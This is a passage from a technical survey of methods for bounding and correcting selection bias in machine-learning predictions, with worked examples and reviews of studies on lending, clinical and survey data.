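Random assignment to decision-makers can narrow the range. In the earlier bail example, some judges released 90% of defendants, and 34% of those released committed misconduct, so the true rate among all defendants is between 0.31 and 0.41. The judges who released 70% give a wider range, 0.21 to 0.51. Since all the judges face the same kinds of defendants, the true rate must lie in every judge's range, and here the most lenient judges' range falls inside the others. It contains the extrapolated estimate of 0.36 but doesn't depend on the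 shape of any curve. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) adapts a result by Balke and Pearl to show that, with two decision-makers, bounds of this kind are as tight as possible. Such bounds don't help with the Texas troopers, who searched a few percent of drivers at most, because the range would run from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

These bounds also require knowing how many cases are missing. A bank that keeps its rejected applications knows this, but someone who downloads a patient data set may not know how many similar people never entered it. The bounds don't apply under concept shift, because no cases are missing.

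### Limiting Δ

The alternative is to assume that Δ lies within some limits. Solving the odds formula for the true rate gives

**p = p̃ / (p̃ + Δ(1 − p̃)).**

If Δ is between 1/2 and 2, a learned rate of 0.3 implies a true rate between 0.18 and 0.46. This assumes that the classifier has learned the sampled rate accurately.

| Learned rate | Δ from 0.8 to 1.25 | Δ from 0.5 to 2 | Δ from 0.25 to 4 |
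|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.016–0.025 | 0.010–0.039 | 0.005–0.075 |
| 0.30 | 0.26–0.35 | 0.18–0.46 | 0.10–0.63 |
| 0.50 | 0.44–0.56 | 0.33–0.67 | 0.20–0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.88–0.92 | 0.82–0.95 | 0.69–0.97 |

These ranges are widest at a learned rate of 0.5 and become narrow when the outcome is rare. With a learned rate of 0.02 and 60% of outcomes recorded, Manski's bounds run from 0.012 to 0.41 because they allow for everyone without a record being positive, which even a loose limit on Δ rules out.

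One can combine the two approaches. In the example where 60% of outcomes are recorded, Manski's bounds already imply that Δ is between 0.31 and 1.95, so an upper limit of 2 on Δ adds nothing. Only the lower limit of 1/2 helps, by reducing the top of the range from 0.58 to 0.46.

Knowing the direction of the distortion can help more than knowing its size. If the selection process clearly favors positives, Δ is at least 1, and an upper limit of 2 gives a range of 0.18 to 0.30.

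### The Δ at which a decision would change

A user who only has to make a decision may not need a limit in advance. If the user acts when the true rate is above t, the decision based on a learned rate p̃ changes when Δ reaches

**[p̃ / (1 − p̃)] / [t / (1 − t)].**

Suppose a clinic follows up patients whose risk is above 0.2. The decision changes at a Δ of 1.7 for a patient with a learned rate of 0.3, and at a Δ of 6 for one with a learned rate of 0.6. A fairly ordinary distortion would change the decision for the first patient, but the clinic can be confident about the second without knowing much about how the data were collected.

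The same calculation applies to a whole population. If Δ is between 1/2 and 2, the distortion cannot change the clinic's decision for anyone with a prediction below 0.11 or above 0.33. Any money for collecting better outcome data should go to the patients in between.

### Limiting the rate among people without outcomes

Δ may be hard to think about when labels are selective, because it describes how past decisions depended on outcomes that nobody knew at the time. In *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) instead limit how much the outcome rate can differ, among people with the same features, between those with recorded outcomes and those without. For example, a lender might assume that rejected applicants are between half and twice as likely to default as similar accepted ones. If 60% of outcomes are recorded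 and the learned rate is 0.3, the true rate is then between 0.24 and 0.42.

One study applied this method to 372,346 personal loan applications at Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The bank funded about a third of them, and 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. Without assumptions about the unfunded loans, the default rate across all applications could be anywhere from 0.7% to 67%. If unfunded loans would have been one to two times as likely to default as similar funded ones, the rate is between 2.0% and 3.3%.

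The assumption also affects how applicants compare in risk. Suppose two applicants both have a learned risk of 2%, but the bank funded 90% of applications like the first and 10% of those like the second. At the limit of two, their risks could be as high as 2.2% and 3.8%. Rambachan and colleagues built a score from these upper bounds. If the bank funded only the safest third of applications, using this score instead of a conventional one would change the decision on 10.1% of all applications.

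They also found the point at which a conclusion fails, often called a breakdown value. Among funded loans, the mean squared error of a conventional score was 0.169 for applicants with below-median income and 0.136 for the rest. This gap could disappear across all applications only if the assumptions allow unfunded applications to be at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar funded ones. The figures illustrate the method well, but the score looks odd. Predicting 2% for everyone would give a mean squared error of about 0.02, so the score was probably far from calibrated even for funded loans.

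### Γ-biased sampling

Sahoo, Lei and Wager (2022), in *Learning from a Biased Sample*, put the limit on selection itself. They call a sample conditionally Γ-biased, for some Γ of at least 1, if for every combination of features x and outcome y

**1/Γ ≤ P(enters the data | x, y) / P(enters the data | x) ≤ Γ.**

Γ limits only the part of selection that the features don't explain, so selection can depend on the features to any degree. Γ = 1 means that selection is independent of the outcome given the features.

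By Bayes' rule, the ratio in the middle is the sampled probability of the outcome divided by its true probability. For a yes-or-no outcome, p̃/p and (1 − p̃)/(1 − p) must therefore both lie between 1/Γ and Γ. Δ is the first ratio divided by the second, so it can be as large as Γ² or as small as 1/Γ². Conversely, any Δ between 1/Γ and Γ satisfies the definition, because the average chance of selection at x lies between the chances for positives and negatives.

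A Γ of 2 is therefore a weaker assumption than a Δ between 1/2 and 2. At a learned rate of 0.3, a Γ of 2 allows true rates from 0.15 to 0.60, which correspond to Δ values from 0.29 to 2.4. Δ can reach its extreme value of 4 only when the true rate is 1/3 and the learned rate is 2/3. For rare outcomes, the two limits are nearly the same because (1 − p̃)/(1 − p) is close to 1.

The definition extends an older one that limited each person's overall chance of selection, including the part due to features. *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean* (2017) narrowed the resulting ranges by assuming, for instance, that the outcome follows a bell curve. Such assumptions don't help with a yes-or-no outcome, because its distribution has no shape to constrain.

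### Training for the worst case

Sahoo and colleagues use Γ to train a model that minimizes its loss (its penalty for errors) in the worst target population that the definition allows. At each x, the outcomes the model predicts badly are more common in that population. This is equivalent to multiplying the weight of the records with the highest losses by Γ and dividing the weight of the rest by Γ. The weights must still average 1, so the records with increased weight make up a share of 1/(Γ + 1). With Γ = 2, the third of the records with the highest losses count double and the others count half.

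To find the worst records, the method trains a second neural network alongside the first. For each x, the second network learns a cut-off, a, above which a loss counts as one of the worst. Both networks minimize the average of

**L/Γ + (1 − 1/Γ)a + (Γ − 1/Γ) max(L − a, 0),**

where L is the ordinary loss on a record. Because networks that fit every training record perfectly leave no losses to reweight, Sahoo and colleagues stop training early.

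One test of the method used the records of 19,571 intensive care patients in the MIMIC-III hospital database to predict how many days each patient would stay. The training data were distorted by resampling patients according to length of stay, and the test data were left undistorted. As Γ rose from 2 to 16, error on the undistorted data fell and error under the training conditions rose. A version based on the older definition improved much less, perhaps because it gave extra weight to kinds of patients that no model predicts well.

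Their other test used real selection. They trained models on 2021 data from the Household Pulse Survey, an online US survey with a response rate of 2% to 10%, to predict a score for anxiety and depression. They tested the models on 423,807 responses to a telephone survey with a response rate of 44%. Worst-case training reduced the loss on the telephone survey, but increasing Γ beyond a certain point raised it again. This is encouraging, but the telephone survey had not recorded the same score in 2021, so they converted its answers using a formula from 2018 data. Finding the best Γ also required outcomes from the telephone survey, which someone with only the online survey would not have.

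A small loss in the worst case is not the same as a small prediction bias. Sahoo and colleagues give an example with two possible outcomes, where the method moves each prediction toward the midpoint between them. Applied to a yes-or-no outcome with squared error, it would move each prediction as close to 0.5 as the limit allows. If a learned rate is 0.3 and Γ is 1.25, the prediction becomes 0.375. That is a sensible precaution against not knowing the direction of the bias, but if selection favored positives, the true rate is below 0.3 and the prediction gets worse. (Their theory covers outcomes that vary continuously, so this is an extension of it.)

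### An upper bound on average loss

In *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, Liu, Wang and Altman (2026) calculate an upper bound on a finished model's average loss in the target population, without asking the user to choose a limit such as Γ. They use the training records and individual records from the target population for at least one variable that affects selection, such as income. For the other variables that might affect selection, they need only the population mean and variance. They don't need any outcomes from the target population.

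The bound is the average over the training records of

**w × φ × loss.**

The weight w corrects for the selection variables observed in the target population. If people on low incomes are half as common in the training data as in the population, their records get a w of 2.

The weight φ allows for selection variables whose full distribution in the target population is unknown. For each record, it is a ratio of two probabilities, both calculated among people with the same values of the observed selection variables. The numerator is the probability of the record's features and outcome in whichever category of the unknown variables makes them most likely. The denominator is their overall probability in the training data.

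Suppose employment affects selection, and 10% of employed and 30% of unemployed patients have a disease. Three-quarters of the patients in the training data are employed, so the overall rate is 15%, and a model without features predicts 0.15 for everyone. φ is 0.30/0.15, or 2, for a patient with the disease and 0.90/0.85, or 1.06, for one without it. If w is 1 for everyone, the model's squared error is 0.128 in the training data and the bound is 0.237. Even if everyone in the population were unemployed, the error would be only 0.233. The bound is slightly higher because it uses the disease rate among the unemployed for patients with the disease and the rate among the employed for those without it, and both rates can't apply to the whole population at once.

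The bound requires selection to be independent of the features and outcome given all the selection variables. Δ can still differ from 1 for the model's own features, as long as recorded variables explain the difference. The requirement rules out selection based on a loan officer's unrecorded impression of an applicant or on a patient's diagnosis. The other main assumption is that every kind of person in the population could also appear in the training data.

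To find the remaining selection variables, Liu and colleagues look for weights that make the training data's means or variances match the population's, and keep the variables that clearly contribute to the weights. They tested the bound on artificial data and on biased training sets they selected from 255,612 participants in All of Us, a large US health research program. The table compares the bound with ordinary weighting by the observed selection variables.

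| Data | Method | Average estimate minus true log loss | Estimate at or above the true loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | New bound | +0.06 | 90% |
| Artificial | Ordinary weighting | −0.03 | 29% |
| All of Us | New bound | +0.06 | 97% |
| All of Us | Ordinary weighting | −0.01 | 82% |

The last column also counts estimates that fell very slightly below the true loss. The comparison favors the bound by design, since even an unbiased estimate would fall below the true loss about half the time. More usefully, the bound wasn't excessively high, and in the All of Us experiments it exceeded the true loss by more than 0.17 only 5% of the time. But the simulated selection depended on recorded variables, as the theory requires, and Liu and colleagues chose prediction tasks where selection made a substantial difference. With small samples or very strong selection, the bound could be too low.

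They then trained models on MIMIC-IV, which covers emergency patients at a single US hospital, and treated All of Us as the target population. For high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes, which both data sets record, the bound was close to the actual increase in loss and much more accurate than the alternatives. For deaths in hospital, the bound also suggested an increase, but this could not be checked because All of Us does not record those deaths. All of Us is also an imperfect stand-in for the US population because it consists of volunteers.

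The method bounds average loss, not prediction bias in a subgroup. Suppose subgroup G is 5% of the population, and a model predicts 1/3 for its members when their true rate is 1/5. This adds 0.018 to the squared error within G but only 0.0009 to the population's average, and understating the rate by the same amount would add just as much. Loss can also rise without bias, because correctly predicting a rate of 0.5 gives an expected squared error of 0.25, while correctly predicting a rate of 0.1 gives 0.09. Liu and colleagues leave bounds for subgroups to future work.

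### How to justify a limit

The next table compares the ranges for a learned rate of 0.3, using the share of recorded outcomes in every row.

| Assumption | 60% of outcomes recorded | 10% recorded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18–0.58 | 0.03–0.93 |
| Γ = 2 | 0.18–0.58 | 0.15–0.60 |
| Δ between 1/2 and 2 | 0.18–0.46 | 0.18–0.46 |
| Rate without records is half to double the rate with them | 0.24–0.42 | 0.17–0.57 |
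| Δ between 1 and 2 | 0.18–0.30 | 0.18–0.30 |

A bound of "a factor of two" can therefore be a strong assumption or no assumption, depending on which quantity it applies to. Users should bound the quantity they have evidence about, then convert that bound to a range for the true rate.

One source of evidence is a related outcome that is known for everyone. Rambachan and colleagues suggest that a lender could use defaults on other credit products, such as credit cards. If credit card and loan outcomes match for 90% of accepted applicants and 90% of rejected applicants, then a 5% credit card default rate among rejected applicants implies that between 5% and 15% of them would default on the loan. The weak point is the assumption that the two outcomes match equally often in both groups.

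Facts about the population can also rule out some kinds of selection. Tudball, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *An Interval Estimation Approach to Sample Selection Bias*, developed this idea for UK Biobank, a study of over 500,000 volunteers with no individual data on people who declined. They found that limits on each person's chance of selection often give implausibly wide ranges, but that adding the response rate and population averages can make the ranges informative. Suppose everyone's chance of selection is between 0.4 and 0.8, and the learned rate is 0.3. These limits alone put the true rate between 0.18 and 0.46. If the overall response rate was 60%, the range shrinks to 0.23 to 0.45, because the lowest rates would require most people to have had a 40% chance of selection, which would put the response rate below 60%.

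An analyst can also leave out a recorded feature that influenced selection and measure the resulting Δ. In the earlier example of two groups of 100, leaving out group membership produced a Δ of 1.17. If the decision-maker's unrecorded information influenced selection no more than group membership did, a limit of about 1.2 is reasonable. But decision-makers may rely most on information missing from the files, such as how a person behaves in an interview, so this limit can be too low.

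Even random sampling produces some difference between sampled and unsampled people, so any assumed limit on that difference should be large enough to allow for chance. *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) calculates how likely it is, under random sampling, that the two groups' averages differ by no more than a given amount. If 600 of 1,000 people are sampled at random and the true rate is 0.3, the rates in the two groups will differ by more than 0.06 about 5% of the time. An analyst who assumes a smaller limit for data selected by a bank or a police force is assuming that the selection balanced the groups more reliably than random sampling would.

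## Correcting the data or the predictions

An analyst who knows Δ or has a reference sample can correct the predictions in four ways. The simplest is to divide the model's predicted odds by Δ, which requires no change to the model. Two others change the training data: reweighting gives some records extra weight to make up for missing ones, and resampling deletes and duplicates records until the outcomes are in the right proportions. The fourth, recalibration, adjusts the trained model's predictions to match the outcomes in a reference sample.

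The table shows them applied to a subgroup G in which everyone has a true rate of 0.2 and Δ is 2. The model in the second row does not have group membership as an input and has learned only part of the distortion, as in the earlier example.

| Situation | No correction | Divide the odds | Weight or resample | Recalibrate within G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent classifier, correct Δ | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
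| Model without group membership, correct Δ | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Consistent classifier, analyst thinks Δ is 3 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

The last column looks best because it assumes a large, undistorted reference sample, which few analysts have.

### Dividing the odds

A prediction of 1/3 has odds of 0.5. Dividing by 2 gives odds of 0.25, which is a probability of 0.2. This correction requires no retraining or access to the training data, so it works even on a model that someone else built. It suits a flexible model trained on plenty of data from a known sampling plan.

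If the analyst divides the odds by 3 instead, the corrected prediction is 0.14, and the distortion has gone from 2 to 2/3. The remaining distortion is the true Δ divided by the number used, so when Δ is 2, any number between 1 and 4 brings the odds closer to the truth in relative terms. A rough estimate of Δ is often better than none, provided it is on the correct side of 1. If Δ were really 0.5, dividing the odds by 2 would turn a prediction of 0.11 into 0.06, when the true rate is 0.2.

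Correcting predictions with an accurate Δ can also make them worse. The model in the second row predicts 0.233, and its odds are only 1.22 times the true odds. Dividing those odds by 2 lowers the prediction to 0.13, so an overstatement of 0.03 becomes an understatement of 0.07. The odds should be divided by 1.22, the distortion in the predictions, but only the distortion in the data can be calculated from a sampling plan.

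The formula also does not correct any other errors. *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* reports that decision trees trained on data with few positives tended to predict too many positives, by as much as 23.4% on average. Dividing by Δ would not remove that excess.

Someone who only needs yes-or-no decisions can move the cut-off instead, for example from 0.5 to 2/3 if Δ is 2.

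Sometimes the decisions are right without any correction. Rome and Kreisel, in *Risk Minimization Under Sampling Bias Arising from Customer Interactions*, consider an internet provider that learns whether a customer's service is faulty only if the customer calls. Suppose all customers call equally often, except that those with a fault call more often if their features put their true fault rate above some level t. Rome and Kreisel prove that if t is at least 0.5, a model trained on the callers makes the best possible decisions at a cut-off of 0.5, because the distortion only raises predictions that were already above the cut-off.

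The predicted probabilities are still wrong. In one of their simulations, t was 0.6, and customers with a true fault rate of 0.9 called with probability 0.5 if they had a fault and 0.2 if they didn't. Δ is then 2.5, and a consistent classifier would predict 0.96 for these customers.

### Weighting the records

Importance weighting normally weights each record by one divided by its chance of selection. This removes the distortion before training, so it can help models that would have learned only part of it. It also works when Δ varies with the features, as long as the analyst knows the selection rate for each kind of record.

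The main drawback of weighting records by the inverse of their selection rate is instability. If 99 records had a selection rate of 0.5 and one had a rate of 0.01, that one record would carry a third of the total weight. Weighting also can't restore people who had no chance of selection, because the data contain no records of them to weight.

The analyst often has to estimate the selection rates with a second model, and Rome and Kreisel point out that this model can add its own errors. A worse problem for differential sampling bias is that the second model usually predicts selection from the features alone, because nobody knows the outcomes of the people left out. Positives and negatives with the same features then get the same weight. Such weights correct the mix of people in the data, but they don't change the sampled rate at those features, so Δ stays the same.

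When selection depends only on the outcome, *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* offers an alternative to weighting. Ordinary training rewards a model for giving a high probability to the observed outcome. The corrected version first divides that probability by the model's implied overall probability of the outcome in the target population. Predicting 9% for a patient who turns out to be ill raises the score a lot if the model implies that 1% of the population has the disease, but not at all if it implies 9%. A model therefore can't improve its score just by treating the disease as common.

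### Balancing the data on purpose

Resampling can correct a distortion, but developers more often introduce one by resampling to balance positives and negatives when one outcome is rare. If 4% of patients have a disease, balancing the classes produces a Δ of 24.

In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) simulated 18 kinds of medical data, with 2,000 data sets of each kind. The outcome affected 50%, 20% or 2% of patients. They trained 30 models on each data set, using six algorithms, each with four balancing methods and without balancing. On average, no balanced model was better calibrated than the models trained without balancing. When the outcome affected 20% or 2% of patients, the balanced models nearly always overestimated risk.

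The damage was greatest for rare outcomes. When 2% of patients had the outcome, logistic regression had a mean squared error of 0.02 without balancing and 0.15 to 0.19 with it. Predicting a risk of zero for everyone would also have scored 0.02. Balancing slightly improved the ranking of patients by support vector machines and random forests, but for most of the other algorithms it made no difference or made the ranking worse.

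*Tipping the Balance* found the same harm in ten real clinical data sets covering 605,842 patients. It also reports each model's calibration intercept, which allows a direct check of the odds formula. The intercept is roughly the number a in the earlier regression, so it should be about −log Δ. The table compares −log Δ with the reported intercept for four of the study's models.

| Predicted outcome | Share with the outcome | −log Δ | Deleting records | Duplicating records | SMOTE |
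|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease | 11.1% | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes | 4.0% | −3.18 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
| Surviving sepsis | 92.6% | +2.53 | +2.54 | +2.53 | +2.54 |
| Death within 48 hours | 4.6% | −3.03 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |

The sepsis model has the opposite sign because most patients survived, so balancing made survival look rarer than it was. Deleting records also gave a value close to the formula's in most of the study's other tasks.

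Duplicating records had much less effect in the last row, where the model was an ensemble of decision trees. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* shows a similar pattern for tree ensembles on census data. The expected calibration error, an average gap between predicted and observed rates, was 0.022 without balancing, 0.039 when the developers gave the rarer outcome more weight, 0.050 when they duplicated its records, and 0.123 when they deleted records of the more common outcome. Random forests trained on duplicated records often stayed well calibrated in Carriero and colleagues' simulations, but the one trained on real hospital data did not.

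A likely explanation is that a deep tree can give a record a branch of its own, where extra copies or weight change nothing. Weights eventually lost their effect on Byrd and Lipton's neural networks too. If this is right, when selection has deleted some negatives, weighting or duplicating the rest might not remove the resulting distortion from such a model.

Researchers could easily have missed the harm from balancing because they rarely looked for it. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviewed 76 papers and found none that evaluated a method with a standard measure of calibration. It also describes a test of 1,566 models on four health databases, in which random resampling generally did not improve the ranking of patients and led to overestimated risks.

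Developers who have already balanced their data can correct the predictions. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* proposes a formula for this and reports that, without it, calibration was very poor in simulations and in data from a stroke trial. But it is simpler to train on the original data and choose a suitable cut-off, as *Tipping the Balance* recommends.

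### Resampling for fairness

Other developers resample to make a model treat groups more equally. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani, 2021) tested six such strategies on four problems. The models predicted who would be jailed in a Kansas county, which apartment buildings in San Jose had safety violations, which students in El Salvador would drop out, and which school fundraising projects would fail. Each program could help only a fixed number of cases, so the researchers measured, for each group, the share of cases needing help that the model found.

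The results were inconsistent. Many of the strategies reduced the gap between groups in the student and fundraising problems, but none closed it in the jail or housing problems.

This doesn't conflict with the studies of balancing, since Lamba and colleagues didn't measure calibration. It also doesn't show that resampling fails to undo a known distortion, because none of the six strategies was designed to undo one. Most of them set a group's share of positives to a chosen figure, such as half. Raising the share from 12% to 50% multiplies the odds by about 7, while raising it from 43% to 50% multiplies them by only 1.3. The same strategy therefore creates a very different Δ in different groups and problems, so a consistent result would have been surprising.

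Choosing a separate cut-off for each group did work in all four problems, with almost no loss of precision. The method also makes sense for differential sampling bias, because a constant Δ leaves the order within a group unchanged, so only the cut-off needs to move. But the outcomes used to choose the cut-offs must be free of that bias. Lamba and colleagues used later records of the same kind as the training data, so any lasting selection bias would have affected both.

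### Recalibrating on a reference sample

Recalibration doesn't require knowing Δ or how much of it the model has learned. The basic version is the regression described earlier, which estimates one number. Platt scaling also estimates a slope, so it can stretch or compress the predictions. Isotonic regression can fit any curve that never falls, so it is more flexible but needs more data.

The flexible versions can fix errors that the odds formula can't. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, SMOTE left one type of tree ensemble with a calibration error of 0.090. The formula raised this to 0.096, while isotonic regression reduced it to 0.026.

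That repair was easy because the developers had created the distortion themselves, so they could set aside 30% of their original records before applying SMOTE and use them as a reference sample. If selection happened before the data reached the developer, recalibrating on held-back records would instead pull the predictions toward the sampled rate. For the model in the second row of the first table, this recalibration could raise the predictions in G from 0.23 to 0.33.

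The analyst also has to recalibrate the affected subgroup separately, because a single adjustment for the whole population corrects the average but not the individual predictions. Using a single Δ for a subgroup in which Δ varies has the same flaw.

Carriero and colleagues tried the basic version of the adjustment on their balanced models. It corrected the average risk but not the slope. The balanced models were still rarely better calibrated than the others, even though the test favoured them by fitting and evaluating the adjustment on the same data.

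### Fairness constraints as a repair

A fairness rule could undo a distortion that nobody has measured. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, study two groups. Group A's records are representative, but each positive in group B enters the data only with probability β, so Δ equals β in group B. They assume that the best yes-or-no classifier is wrong about each person with the same probability η, so everyone's true rate is either η or 1 − η.

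If η and β are both 1/3, members of B with a true rate of 2/3 have a sampled rate of 0.4, and the rest have a lower one, so an ordinary classifier with a cut-off of 0.5 rejects all of B. The equal opportunity rule requires the classifier to accept the same share of the positives in each group. Under this rule, it can't reject everyone in B without also rejecting everyone in A, which would cause many errors. The best classifier still satisfies the rule in the distorted data, because positives in B go missing regardless of their features.

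If B makes up a share r of the population, training with this rule recovers the best classifier when

**(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β − η) > 0.**

In the example, the left side is 0.22 if B is a quarter of the population, so the repair works. If B is four-fifths, the left side is −0.02 and the repair fails, because A is too small for errors there to matter enough. Demographic parity, which requires accepting the same share of *everyone* in each group, fails even under mild distortion, because with positives missing from B, the best classifier accepts a smaller share of B's records than of A's.

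The developer doesn't need to know β to use the constraint, but the proof assumes that the two groups have equal outcome rates. A developer who knows the rates are equal can calculate β by comparing the groups' odds in the training data and then weight the records, which Blum and Stangl show also works. The constraint has an advantage when, in addition to the sampling bias, some of B's positives are mislabeled, because the simple weighting method can then fail.

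This correction also fixes only the decisions. A member of B with a true rate of 2/3 is accepted, but the sampled rate for members of B with the same features is still 0.4.

Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, prove that Blum and Stangl's general conditions are necessary as well as sufficient in this model. The guarantees weaken when they relax the model's assumptions. If true rates can take any value, the guarantee covers only people whose rates are far enough from 0.5, which excludes those whose decisions are easiest to change. For an arbitrary type of classifier, Δ has to be close to 1. If the best classifier would survive distortions of up to 5%, Δ must be between 0.95 and 1.05, a distortion so small that correcting it would matter little. They also show that recovery eventually becomes impossible if selection and mislabeling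 keep repeating, as they might when each classifier's decisions determine the next one's training data.

### Limiting whom the model serves

Chauhan, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Sample selection bias in machine learning for healthcare*, propose making no prediction for patients unlike those in the training data. They train one neural network to predict whether a patient would have been in the study and another to predict the patient's risk. They use the second network only for patients who, according to the first, would have been in the study. A variant uses one network for both tasks. Both methods need the features of patients left out of the study, but not their outcomes.

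In tests on artificial data, an ordinary network's AUC was on average more than 7% lower for the whole target population than for patients like those in the study. The new methods came closer to the higher AUC than the alternatives did. Two standard corrections, filling in the missing outcomes and one form of weighting, did worse than making no correction.

The comparison favors the new methods, because Chauhan and colleagues scored them only on the patients those methods accepted but scored the ordinary network on everyone. A model can look better by declining the hard cases. The artificial selection rule was also unusually misleading. It combined the outcome with a second rule based on the features, in a way that let a network fit the selected patients almost perfectly by learning a pattern that was wrong for nearly all the others.

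Refusing to predict is sensible when the training data contain nobody like the patient. It doesn't help with differential sampling bias, and the method assumes that selection depends only on the features. In the earlier example, selection kept 600 of the 1,000 people, so the first network would learn that people with these features usually enter the data and would accept them. The second network would then predict 1/3.
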